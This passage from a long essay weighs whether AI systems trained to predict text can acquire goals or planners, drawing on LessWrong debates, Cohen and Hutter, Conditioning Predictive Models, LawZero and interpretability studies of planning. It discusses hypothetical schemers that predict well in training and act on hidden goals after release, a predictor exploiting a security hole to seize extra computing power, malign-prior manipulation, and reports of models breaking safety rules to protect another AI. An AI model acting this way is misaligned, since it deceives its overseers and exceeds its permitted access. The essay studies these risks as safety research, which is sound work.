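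*Tools want to become agents*, a shorter LessWrong post, argues that a tool may be its owner's most capable resource, so the best plan it could recommend for almost any goal might be to turn it into an agent with that goal. A commenter replied that Google Maps doesn't send people to Timbuktu when they want directions to an English town. Asking a predictor which plan would work best invites this kind of advice, but asking whether a given plan will work does not.

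### The hashed password

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion came up with a text whose next words are best predicted by doing something. The writer has just made up a random password, gives its SHA-256 hash, and introduces a plausible guess at the password. A hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing a password's hash is easy, but the only known practical way to recover a random password from its hash is to try candidates until one matches.

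If the password is eight random letters and digits, there are 62^8, or about 218 trillion, possibilities. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over them has a log loss of 33, while one that finds the password has a loss near zero. A computer that tests ten billion candidates a second could test them all in about six hours. The commenter also mentioned getting the password by using physical force on the writer or offering them five dollars.

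Somebody objected that a language model has no opportunity to do any of this, because it must produce the next words immediately and nothing in its training resembles a period of free action before the answer. The commenter agreed, and said this was why such models would fall short of human ability. A person who could act in the background before answering would probably get the password.

That discussion took place when the debate was about GPT-4. Internal reasoning has since given predictors the period of free action they lacked, and a predictor that can write and run code could carry out the search. Prediction-only training would reward one of the commenter's methods, searching for the password, because it still works on the old texts in a fixed dataset. Paying the writer doesn't work unless developers have connected the system to live communications and the writer can be reached. Learning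 to search would therefore not be enough to make a predictor start bribing people.

Fixed data keeps a predictor from gaining by changing the answer, but the predictor can still gain by acquiring more resources to find the answer, which was Langosco's own example. A search on twice as many machines takes half as long, however old the text is. If the training computer had a security hole that let the system run its search on other machines, the system would get more passwords right, and training would reinforce the steps that led it to exploit the hole.

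### Inner optimizers and good behaviour in training

An inner optimizer is a search process that arises inside a trained network and has its own objective. Many would be harmless. For example, a network contains an inner optimizer if it considers several ways to analyse a passage, estimates which will give the best prediction and uses that one. If its estimates are poor, it makes poor predictions.

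A 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues describes the worrying case, an inner optimizer whose objective extends past the current example and which represents that it is being trained. Training would change the optimizer if it performed badly, so it would preserve its objective by performing well during training, then act on that objective after release. During training, it would behave identically to an honest network.

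The examples in that paper involve agents trained by reinforcement. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, complain that people have since applied the earlier paper's conclusion to every kind of training, although it claims only that such deception *could* happen. They therefore wrote out a version of the argument for imitation learners, networks trained to predict what a person would do in a given situation, and tried to refute it.

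Defenders of the worry appeal to simplicity to explain why training would produce a planner with its own goal when nothing rewards one. A network that needs a capable planner anyway could pair it with some short, arbitrary goal. The planner would work out that predicting accurately is the best way to survive training, so the network wouldn't need separate machinery for honest prediction. This argument is fairly persuasive for a robot that runs a factory, which has to plan in the world to do its job. Predicting recorded text in one pass doesn't require such planning, so a network without it should be simpler and equally accurate. A predictor that reasons at length falls in between, because it needs to plan its own thinking.

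### The gradient reply

The most careful opponent in the comments under Langosco's post put the objection in mathematical terms. Let P_m be the mix of questions and outcomes found in a world where people use predictor m. Developers collect data from that world and train a new predictor, μ, to minimise

L_m(μ) = the average loss of μ on data drawn from P_m.

Ordinary training changes the predictor μ by following the gradient of its loss on fixed data, so μ gains nothing from being able to change the data. If the recording shows a busy street, a network that puts 99% of its probability on a blank image has a loss of at least 4.6 on that frame, whatever it could do to a real camera. A predictor that seizes the camera would instead do well on L_μ(μ), its loss in the world it has shaped. The two losses are easy to confuse because they are equal for any predictor that has no effect on the world.

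The commenter then asked where the process would settle if developers kept retraining on new data. A predictor can only be stable if no other predictor would do better in the world it has created, so the relevant quantity is

L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m),

or how far the predictor falls short of the best one for its own world. Making the world easier to predict helps the competition just as much, so it gains nothing by this measure.

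Langosco found two loopholes. A predictor could fill its input with pure noise, so that no predictor could beat chance and the shortfall would be zero. It could also seize more computing power than the predictors in the comparison have. The commenter answered that the first outcome would be unstable, because as long as a little signal remains in the noise, training rewards predicting that signal and gives no credit for adding more noise, which moves the system away from chaos. The commenter's answer to the second loophole was that the competing predictors could use the extra computing power too.

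The commenter's answers hold when developers keep retraining on new data. But Langosco's post was about a single training run on a fixed dataset, where the worry is that a capable system could work out how to influence the world without having practised doing so.

The two also disagreed about how such a system could develop. Langosco held that a planner would predict well throughout training, at first because it didn't know better and later to hide its planning. Langosco therefore thought training wouldn't obviously favour the honest network, but admitted not knowing which of the two it would tend to find. The commenter answered that training improves a network by small changes, so before there is a planner that can always tell whether it is still in training, there will be one that sometimes gets this wrong. When that planner wrongly concludes that training is over, it gives a worse prediction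 in order to influence the world, even though nobody is acting on its predictions, and training weakens whatever produced the error.

The strength of the gradient reply depends on how often the half-formed schemer slips. Suppose each slip means predicting 90% where the evidence supports 70%, which raises expected loss by 0.154. If it slips once in a thousand predictions, the average increase is 0.00015, which is small but steady. Even if it slips once in a billion, a run over ten trillion tokens would contain about 10,000 slips, each followed by a correction.

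Long reasoning weakens this protection. If developers score only the final prediction, a run with ten million questions has ten million scored outputs, and a one-in-a-billion slip will probably never occur. In ordinary prediction training, the program calculates corrections from the network's intended arithmetic. If the network accidentally disturbed its hardware and got a better score, the disturbance would receive no systematic credit, whereas trial-and-error training credits whatever came before the good score.

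### Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals

Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would let everyone die if they had it. They argue that an imitation learner that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, and that training pushes it towards imitating humans well. A critic replied that nobody has ever had such power, so there are no data on what a faithful imitation would do with it.

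Either way, the observation doesn't apply well to predictors in general. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) distinguishes imitating people from predicting them, because a predictor might forecast the work of people more able than any it has seen. A predictor that estimates the truth of statements has no human to resemble. If training selects thoughts because they lead to accurate answers, the thoughts can become unlike anything a person would think.

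Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a predictor needs goals to direct its attention, and their answer to this argument is more useful here. They accept for the sake of argument that the network contains a goal-directed part that decides what to compute. To choose well, this part needs some model of what its choices do. In one possible model, a choice affects only later calculations and, through them, the prediction. In another, the choices control a physical computer on Earth and may have effects outside it. Both models fit all past experience equally well, because no choice has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before it finished. The first model is simpler, so the attention-directing part should learn that one and never look for ways to affect anything outside the computation.

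Cohen and Hutter argue that a good predictor doesn't automatically have the second model, even if it already has a detailed model of Earth, computers included. They say a model of Earth contains only the choices the system actually makes. To compare options, the system must work out what would happen if it made other choices, and for that it needs an extra rule connecting each imagined choice to the state of a particular machine.

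This reply also applies to written reasoning on a sealed computer, where a thought still affects only later thoughts and the answer. It fails for a predictor with live tools, because a search query or a program has effects outside the network and returns results before the answer is due. A model that covers only the computation then no longer fits what the predictor observes. That model's simplicity advantage may also be smaller for a system that reasons in words, because the system's training text includes many descriptions of language models running on servers.

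Yudkowsky later argued, in 2023, that a network able to predict human planning must contain a planner, which would discover that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a set of actions and a model of their effects, and then only outputs a plan. If it works out which emails would get some computers built, the computers won't get built unless something sends the emails. They add that human planning is somewhat lazy, and that predicting it doesn't require ruthless planning. In a reasoning system, though, something does carry out part of the plan. The system pursues the thought it chooses to pursue next, and the scaffold runs the tool calls it writes.

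Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a competent imitator of human decisions should recover the planning process behind them. Cohen and Hutter also take from it the claim that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler description than "achieve this as a human would", so the imitator might learn the simpler one. They reply that the whole dataset rules this out, since no human has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task. That reply works for imitation but helps little when training rewards thoughts for accuracy, because more effective thinking then scores better.

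Long reasoning doesn't affect two of Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals. The first answers Paul Christiano, who suggested in 2016 that a predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data and plan to insert a few well-timed falsehoods. Cohen and Hutter point out that these beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. A hypothesis that picks our world from the same collection without any beings is shorter. If describing the beings took 100 extra bits, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would give their hypothesis about 1/10^30 of the shorter one's weight. This reply also applies to LawZero's posterior, which uses a prior that favours short descriptions. The second rebuttal concerns a model that comes to treat its own output as a story about an AI taking over. Cohen and Hutter say that a human author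 couldn't write a plan that works in reality, so a faithful imitation of a human author couldn't either.

Cohen and Hutter give two replies to the concern about deception. The first is that an inner planner has no reason to represent a world that continues after the present computation, since that belief would never have improved a prediction. The second is that the planner's only useful job during training is to let through the output of whichever part of the network computes the prediction, which requires no planning. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed connection, or reuse its machinery for something that improves accuracy. The planner couldn't prevent this, because it can only keep performance high by approving the prediction, so it has no way to influence how training changes the network. Cohen and Hutter say this argument isn't conclusive.

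I​t is a good argument about a network that answers at once.

A predictor that reasons at length needs a planner to choose which line of thought to try next, so we should expect training to keep and improve the planner. Only the planner's aims for the outside world would be useless for prediction. Removing those aims while keeping the planner takes a more precise correction than removing a useless planner.

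Developers who train thoughts by reinforcement often add a penalty for straying too far from the original predictive model, hoping to keep the result safe. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that this penalty does not reliably restrain the learner when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. Bengio is a co-author, and the people most confident that pure imitation is safe don't extend that confidence to a reinforcement learner built on it.

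### The weakest step

The early steps of the argument from inner choices are hard to dispute. Difficult predictions require decisions about what to compute, and training tunes those decisions. The weak point is the inference that a model that uses familiar options well will also use any new option that would help.

This view assumes that the network represents accuracy as a target and checks new possibilities against it. The network might instead have learned thousands of habits, such as going back to the definitions when two results conflict, or stopping when three methods agree. Such habits improve predictions without giving the network any way to recognise a security hole as an opportunity. Similarly, evolution tuned human choices for reproduction over a very long time, yet most men don't see donating to a sperm bank as a great opportunity.

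The comparison with humans is only partly reassuring, because humans did become planners, though with other aims. In a post, Langosco similarly argues that predictors may end up pursuing something other than the accuracy they were trained for. Researchers can measure whether networks trained on text learn search or only habits.

Written reasoning makes the move more plausible than it was in 2022. A system that thinks in words can write down "get access to a faster machine" as easily as "check the arithmetic", and the process that chooses between ordinary thoughts can then choose between these two. But how far the system has to generalise depends mostly on its training. Breaking into another machine would be a large departure from anything training had rewarded if the system's inner steps never reached beyond a sealed computer. It would be a much smaller departure if developers had trained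 the system with live tools, because some outside actions would already be among the choices that training had tuned for accuracy.

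## The view that the goals belong to the people a model predicts

On the third view, the worrying goals in a text predictor's output come from the people it predicts, and the model has no goals of its own. People wrote its training text, and many of them had goals, such as selling shares, winning a lawsuit or persuading a reader. A model that predicts these people well will produce text that serves their goals. It could therefore write out a scheme without containing the kind of planner that Langosco describes.

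### A simulator and its characters

In 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, some researchers began to describe text predictors as simulators. To generate text, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token according to its probabilities and adds that token to the text. In the simulator account, the model is like the laws of physics, and the growing text is like events that unfold under those laws. The laws of physics govern how a student's pen moves during an exam, but a wrong answer is the student's mistake. In the same way, a character in the text can have beliefs and goals that the model doesn't have.

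This account fits the behavior of models trained only to predict. The same model writes both sides of a negotiation, lets a villain's plan fail if the plot requires it, and drops a character for good when the scene changes. An agent with a stake in the story would do none of this. In principle, a predictor can predict agents with any goals and any level of skill up to its own.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* accepts that claim but focuses on the world rather than the author. What people write depends on what is happening around them, so a good predictor has to model events as well as authors. It also has to model how some of those events end up as text in a dataset, a process the paper compares to a camera. A prompt can specify what the camera has recorded, but not the state of the world that produced the recording.

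### Goals in the text and goals in the model

When a seller bluffs in a generated transcript, the goal belongs to the seller in the text, not to the model. The model would have a goal of its own if it shifted its probabilities so that sellers in its transcripts did better than real sellers do.

Researchers could test whether a goal belongs to the model or to the people it predicts. Suppose they take 1,000 real transcripts of house sales, cut each one in the middle and let the model write the rest. In the real transcripts, sellers got their asking price 40% of the time. If the model's sellers also get it about 40% of the time, the model is just predicting people who want money. If they get it 52% of the time, the model favours sellers, since chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than three points. That bias could still be an ordinary error, but it would look much more like a goal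 if the model also favoured sellers in novels, contracts and advice columns.

A perfectly calibrated predictor cannot serve a goal of this second kind, because doing so would move some probability away from its correct value. (Predictions that affect their own outcome are an exception, since more than one answer can then be correct.) Real predictors are never perfectly calibrated, so somebody has to check whether their errors point in a common direction. But nobody can test for every possible goal, and many important questions have no real continuations to compare the predictions with. A model that recognised the test could also behave well during it.

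### A forecast in an analyst's voice

If a language model is a predictor, its chain of thought is a prediction of how somebody would reason. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that people can trust the reasoning only if they know what sort of reasoner the model is predicting at each step. On this account, a prompt such as "think step by step" helps by making the model more likely to predict a good reasoner and by splitting a hard prediction into easier ones, but neither effect makes the reasoner honest.

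For example, a user might want to know whether a regulator will approve a new drug, and the evidence supports a probability of 40%. The prompt reads like a research note from a bank that is selling the drug company's shares. Six facts are relevant. Three each double the odds of approval and three each halve them, so a writer who used all six would still arrive at 40%. An analyst at this bank would probably mention all three encouraging facts and only one of the discouraging ones. The odds would then go from 2:3 to 8:3, and the analyst would conclude that approval has a 73% chance.

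Every sentence in the note can be true. The model has also predicted the text correctly, because analysts in that position do write notes like this. The extra 33 points come from the analyst's interest in the sale, and the model can produce them without having any interest in it.

The prompt doesn't have to name the analyst. Suppose the model assigns a 60% probability to an analyst at the selling bank and 40% to an independent one. It then generates an upbeat first sentence, which half of the bank's analysts would write but only a tenth of the independent ones would. Given that sentence, the probability that the author is the bank's analyst rises to 0.30/0.34, or 88%. Another run might start with a sober sentence and settle on the independent analyst. A model that answers at once can average over the possible authors, but each chain of thought tends to narrow to one of them, and a longer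 chain leaves more room for that author's arguments.

Training on outcomes would discourage this. If developers score only the final forecast against what regulators decided, answering 73% when the evidence supports 40% raises the expected log loss by 0.23, which is a large penalty. The model would learn to avoid the bank's voice or to discount what it says. But training that scores every token of human-written text rewards the model for reproducing the slant.

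### When the likeliest author is an AI

An interested analyst is a fairly mild case. The main concern in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is that the model will predict a dangerous AI. An exceptionally strong chess game from 1990 was almost certainly played by humans, while one from 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, as AI systems improve, asking a model for better reasoning makes it more likely to predict the reasoning of an AI, which might have its own goals.

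The paper gives an early example in which one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it with the statement that an AI writer had written it. That model had further training after its prediction training, which might have taught it to describe itself that way, so the example is weak evidence about models trained only to predict.

The argument rests on comparing two small probabilities. Suppose a user asks for a paper, dated next year, that completely solves the problem of making AI safe. The model might assign a probability of 1 in 100,000 to people writing it by then, and 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing and planting a fake solution to manipulate readers. If the paper exists, the hostile AI is then about 100 times more likely than people to have written it. The model's prediction of such a paper could do damage even if the model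 isn't superintelligent, just as a person trying hard to write what a hostile AI would write would give bad advice.

Users could describe a world in which advanced AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories. But a prompt describes observations, which a hostile AI could fake, so no prompt can push the probability of a hostile AI below the model's estimate that one already exists.

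The paper's preferred solution is to have the model predict only humans, including when it reasons step by step. This could waste much of the model's ability, which the paper calls a serious problem. The model has to manage its chain of thought as a scratchpad, and notes in a human style may not suit it, because subtasks that people find easy may be hard for the model, or the other way round. Developers could ask for a person with the same strengths and weaknesses as the model, but the model may infer that such a person is really an AI. They could also ask for a person who plans the work around an AI's strengths, but that would reveal that AIs exist in that person's world.

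The paper also accepts much of the second view. It says that any competent predictor will probably plan how to use its own computing resources, and so will contain some kind of inner optimizer. The hope is that prediction is a simple enough objective for training to keep that optimizer aimed at prediction.

### Recording who said what

Bengio accepts part of this diagnosis in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). People wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so the patterns a model learns from it reflect those goals. Self-preservation, for example, appears throughout human writing. In *AI Safety* (2026), Lu and Bengio suggest that imitation could explain misbehaviour that doesn't help with the user's task, such as a model breaking safety rules to protect another AI.

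LawZero's remedy is epistemic contextualization, which means rewriting the training data to separate the fact that somebody said something from what they said. In Lu and Bengio's example, a company's statement that its product is safe becomes a record that the company said so on a certain date. The record leaves open whether the product is safe, and the Predictor answers that question using all of its evidence.

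Bengio and colleagues set these requirements:

- Every record has one of two labels. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records that a named agent said something, and gives the source, the venue and the time.
- Anything that is not clearly a factual observation counts as a communication act.
- The Predictor trains only on data in this form, which is why the safety argument requires training from scratch.
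- When a record reports a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its possible explanations.
- Documents that the system retrieves later go through the same process before the Predictor sees them.

In the drug example, the record would show that an analyst at the selling bank predicted approval. Suppose such an analyst would write this 95% of the time if approval were coming and 85% of the time if it weren't. The statement would then raise the probability of approval only from 40% to about 43%. If an independent analyst would write it 75% of the time if approval were coming and 25% of the time if it weren't, the same statement would raise the probability to 67%. The Predictor can use the analyst's motive to interpret the claim without adopting it.

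The inner steps also differ, because an ordinary chain of thought predicts what a reasoner would write next, whereas LawZero's Predictor scores claims for truth. If the network has learned to treat statements in the factual form as claims about facts, it can answer from the evidence without predicting what an imagined author would say.

Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the records are communication acts, so the network gets little direct practice with facts. It could learn that the factual form means "what a well-informed person would say", and it would then be predicting an imagined reasoner again. Bengio and colleagues expect training to prevent this because one fact can explain what many different people wrote. If a drug works, that helps to explain the trial report, the doctors' letters and the patients' posts. They treat this as an assumption, and suggest testing it by asking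 about the same claim in both forms and comparing the answers. The argument seems strong where writers disagree or have different motives, but it is weaker where they all share a slant, because the slant then explains the records about as well as the truth does.

The paper gives no algorithm for the rewriting. Most text on the internet has no reliable author or date, and there is too much of it for people to label, so another AI system would presumably have to do the work and could make mistakes. Choosing between the two labels also takes judgement. One of the paper's examples of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, which scientists inferred from many measurements. Somebody has to decide which inferences are settled enough to count as verified, and the Predictor will then treat those as given.

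### A schemer as the best explanation of the data

Labelling the records correctly doesn't rule out a scheming agent behind all of them. This worry goes back to Paul Christiano's argument about the universal prior, which Cohen and Hutter tried to answer. Mark Xu restates the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The universal prior covers every computer program that could have produced a sequence of data, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. An ideal predictor, called a Solomonoff inductor, keeps the programs that match the data so far and averages their predictions. Christiano's argument runs as follows:

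1. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings could evolve in a few of these.
2. The beings could work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with the universal prior, and that what happens in an easily described part of their own universe counts as a prediction.
3. They could copy the data from our world faithfully until an important decision comes up, and then write a falsehood that serves them.

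This is only a problem if the program containing the beings is short. A program that models our universe directly has to describe our laws of physics and then specify where in our universe the data come from. If these take 400 and 300 bits, the program is 700 bits long. The other program might need 400 bits to describe the beings' universe and 50 to specify where in it they write. The beings care only about data that feed into important decisions, so picking out our data might take just 60 more. That program would be 510 bits long, so it would get far more weight. These numbers are invented, but they show how the beings could save bits by working out which data matter.

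Cohen and Hutter's shorter alternative, which leaves out the beings, works only if a few lines of code can define "important". If the definition is long, simulating somebody who discovers it might take less code, but nobody can calculate which program is shorter.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth came to take the argument more seriously because a Solomonoff inductor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, which may let outsiders influence its predictions. Wyeth still has many reservations. A commenter on the post remained unconvinced, pointing out that any real system could only approximate such an inductor, so the argument might not apply to real systems.

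*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* makes a more general case for the worry, one that doesn't depend on this prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar danger, in which a future AI runs many simulations of a predictor to influence the real one's predictions. A predictor would ignore this possibility if it assumed that its data came from one particular physical process, but not if it considered every way the data could have arisen. For the second kind of predictor, no prompt could rule out being in a simulation, because the same prompt could appear in one. LawZero's predictor looks more like the second kind, because its posterior covers an enormous collection of causal models.

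In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of a malicious agent without being one. If a scheming agent did become the leading explanation of the data, people could find it by querying the Predictor for its explanations. The system would also become more cautious, because a posterior that assigns high probability to a malicious agent also assigns high probability to harm, and the guardrail then withholds answers. The remaining case, a schemer hidden in the network's weights, would count as a departure from the posterior, so the rarity argument would cover it.

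The reply works well for a schemer inside our world, such as a company that has planted thousands of false reports. It doesn't work for Christiano's beings, because the harm they intend happens in our world, not in the one their hypothesis describes. If they write that an answer led to no harm, their hypothesis gives harm from that answer a low probability, and the guardrail releases it. The theorem doesn't rule this out either, because it measures danger by the posterior's own predictions. The worry is remote for any real predictor, since a neural network can't run programs that contain whole universes. It is more of a problem for a safety argument that uses the exact posterior as its standard of honesty.

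### When somebody carries out a character's plan

If a pension fund buys the drug company's shares because of the 73% forecast, it loses the same amount whether the goal of making the sale succeed was the model's own or that of somebody it predicted. Likewise, when a scaffold sends emails or runs code that a character writes, the effect on other people doesn't depend on whose goal it was.

Whether the goal belongs to the character or to the model matters a great deal for preventing the harm. A character's goal normally ends with the text, so a user who suspects the forecast can start again and ask the same model to predict an independent auditor, who has no reason to protect the analyst. If the model itself wanted the sale to succeed, the auditor's answer would be biased the same way. Any scheme that uses a model to check its own answers, including LawZero's guardrail, depends on this difference.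 Researchers can also use the difference to tell the second and third views apart, by asking one question in many voices and seeing whether the bias changes with the voice.

The protection is weaker in a system that reasons at length. A scaffold that saves a character's notes and feeds them back can keep one character and its goal going for weeks. Further training can also make a character permanent. When developers reward the chains of thought that lead to good answers, they select among the reasoners the model could predict, and the one they select may come to appear whatever the prompt says. If that reasoner has aims beyond answering the question, those aims are then a stable tendency of the model, even if they began as a predicted character's. *Conditioning Predictive Models* leaves open whether models trained by reinforcement on human feedback still count as predictors. The claim that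 the model has no goals of its own is therefore more convincing for a model that has only learned to predict text than for one whose reasoning developers have trained.

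## Does learning to predict teach a network to plan?

Bengio's team and Langosco could both be right that good prediction takes some planning and still disagree about whether that planning is dangerous, which depends on what the network plans.

Nearly all the experiments on planning in prediction-trained networks concern the planning of sentences. A person plans a sentence when they say "an" because the word "accountant" is coming, which only requires knowing how the sentence will continue. Choosing words so that a client will sell some shares is planning to change the world. That also requires an idea of how the client will react and a preference for one reaction over another.

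### Preparing for later words

At each position in a text, a language model computes a large set of internal numbers, its hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. Computations at later positions can also use that hidden state. So when training adjusts the network to lower the loss on the fiftieth token, part of the adjustment applies to the computation at the tenth. Ordinary prediction training can therefore reward a network for computing something early because it will be useful later.

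*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether learning to predict teaches a network to plan. Other researchers had found that they could often predict words several tokens ahead from a network's hidden state. The network might compute information it doesn't yet need and store it for later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the information that helps it predict the next token might also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" networks, blocking every training correction that would run from a later prediction back to an earlier position. A myopic network can still read its past hidden states, but it never learns to prepare them for later predictions.

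The first experiment used an artificial task that a small network can hardly do without preparation. Ordinary networks had errors of 0.1 or less. The myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, and a network that always answers zero has an error of 1.26. So networks learn to prepare when a task requires it.

Planning ahead mattered much less on real text. A small GPT-2 model had a log loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size.

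Wu and colleagues also estimated that the ordinary GPT-2's loss on present tokens was about 0.02 higher because some of its computation served later ones. The gradient reply to Langosco, that training on fixed data never rewards a worse answer now, therefore has an exception within a single passage. Later positions can reuse the earlier computation, although the network still gains nothing from the guesses themselves.

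Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, repeated the comparison with tiny networks trained on children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, so the myopic networks typically gave the right token less than half as much probability. The myopic networks represented parts of speech about as well, so grammar didn't explain the difference. Preparation seemed to matter for broader properties of a story, such as how far along it was.

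An analysis of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, found that the internal features with an unusually strong influence on later tokens often had to do with code and other formal text. Yet these features contributed less than others to predicting the coming words from the hidden state. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation for look-ahead and means that reading a future word off a hidden state is weak evidence that the network prepared for that word.

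How far ahead a network looks also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information these shared with the codes for later text. The states held information about tokens well beyond the next one when a model had to find a path, but mostly about the next token when it worked with an artificial grammar. Training models to predict several tokens at once made only a modest difference. If the material matters more than the training objective, a predictor trained on hard questions will probably look further ahead than one trained on children's stories.

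### Choosing a rhyme before the line

In rhyming verse, researchers can look for a plan at the line break, before the model starts the line that has to rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers built a more readable approximation of the model and traced which of its features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) led to that word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

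The team then suppressed those features in the real model and added one for "green". This changed the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. The plan also shaped the rest of the line. When the team suppressed "rabbit", the model called the hunger a powerful habit instead of comparing it to a starving animal.

This is good evidence that the model plans a sentence, though it comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Haiku was a commercial assistant that Anthropic had trained further after the prediction stage, so the study can't show that prediction taught the model to plan its rhymes.

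One of the researchers, commenting on the LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, argued that training a network only to predict rewards planning at least one word ahead. When a model is asked what to call somebody who studies the stars, it has to predict "astronomer" before it can choose "an" over "a".

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether the openly available Qwen-3 models plan. They set two conditions for planning. The model must contain a representation of a future word that causes it to write that word (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an" if the next word is "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Of the models they traced, only the largest,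 with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the "accountant" features made successful models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them made failing models much better.

Those models had also been trained to follow instructions, but an appendix reports the same test on versions without that training. These did slightly better on "a" and "an", though the instruction-trained versions did better on a similar task that involved counting. Training on prediction alone therefore seems to be enough for a model to plan a word ahead.

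Rhymes were harder. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could push it towards a different rhyme in about 40% of cases. The model had a target rhyme in advance, but the words it wrote before the new rhyme didn't make that rhyme easier to reach.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, about half of them without instruction tuning. They took the average difference in a model's activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activity at the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme of the second line. By itself, that is little evidence of planning, because the end of the first line is where the model stores the sound it has to match, so changing the activity there is rather like changing the prompt.

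Their better test removes the first line and the last word of the second, then asks the model to finish what is left. If it still completes "bathed in a golden" with "light" when nothing shows that a rhyme is wanted, the earlier words in the line were already leading to "light". All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines that the researchers had steered towards a new rhyme passed the test nearly as often, so the subject of the first line can't fully explain the result. Models without instruction tuning also passed, though tuned ones generally did better.

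The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues test whether the words before the rhyme help at all. Hanna and Ameisen's test is harder to pass, because it requires a steered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line does. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break in models from three families, more easily in the larger ones. But when they swapped that activity between prompts, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on it. The others may get the rhyme without planning, by attending to the last word when they need it.

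Hanna and Ameisen suggest why prediction training might produce so little planning. During training, the network always predicts the next token from the real preceding text, an arrangement called teacher forcing. Suppose it fails to anticipate "accountant" and gives "an" a probability of 30% instead of 90%. Its log loss on that token is 1.1 higher, but the text then supplies "an", and the network can still predict "accountant". A model writing its own text could write "a" instead, have to continue from there, and end up with the wrong profession. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect more pressure to plan when models train on text they wrote themselves, as in reinforcement learning.

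The same pressure applies to a predictor trained to write out its thoughts before giving the answer that developers score, because a bad early thought stays in the text and makes what follows worse. The experiments on prediction-only models therefore probably understate how much such a system would learn to plan, even if developers score only the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Models tuned to act

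Training a model to act can make its predictions worse, which suggests that planning is not simply part of good prediction. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models, with versions that developers had tuned on human ratings of whole answers. The tuned versions were worse at predicting text on nine collections, including chat data of the kind used for tuning. More prediction training on each collection did not close the gap.

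The tuned models also repeated wording across their answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues drew 100 answers from a model for each of 80 prompts. The most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 of a tuned model's 100 answers, often in the same place. The researchers call such passages anchor spans and think they work like a hidden outline.

The proposed explanation is that a model writing text has to continue from its own earlier words. It can't prepare for what comes next if those words leave every continuation open, so it benefits from making its own future text predictable. A model predicting other people's text has to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. When continuing their own writing, tuned models gave the most likely next token an average probability of almost 90%, compared with less than 70% for untuned models.

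Li and colleagues interpret this as thinking ahead, and they add that a simple readout from the hidden state predicts a tuned model's next few words more accurately than an untuned model's. But stock phrases are easy to predict, and the untuned models' hidden states predicted the tuned models' words better than the tuned models' hidden states predicted the untuned models' words. Repetition explains much of the result, and any remaining planning is about how to write an essay.

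Still, the trade-off gives Bengio's side some support, because it suggests that a system can become very good at predicting without learning to commit to a course of action. The support is weaker for a predictor that reasons. It has to continue from its own notes, so, like an agent, it benefits from making them orderly and predictable. Li and colleagues suggest building systems that pass questions between a separate predictor and agent, which is similar to LawZero's proposal to put a predictor around or inside an agent.

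A newer study, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), measures prediction and action in the same model at the same 710 decision points from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. To score prediction, the researchers compare the probability the model gives to the actual result of an action with the probability it gives to a mismatched result. To score action, they let the model reason and choose 64 times at each point and count its choices. Measuring both matters because a model could know exactly what an action will lead to without using that knowledge to choose. LawZero wants its Predictor to treat its own answers this way.

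### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

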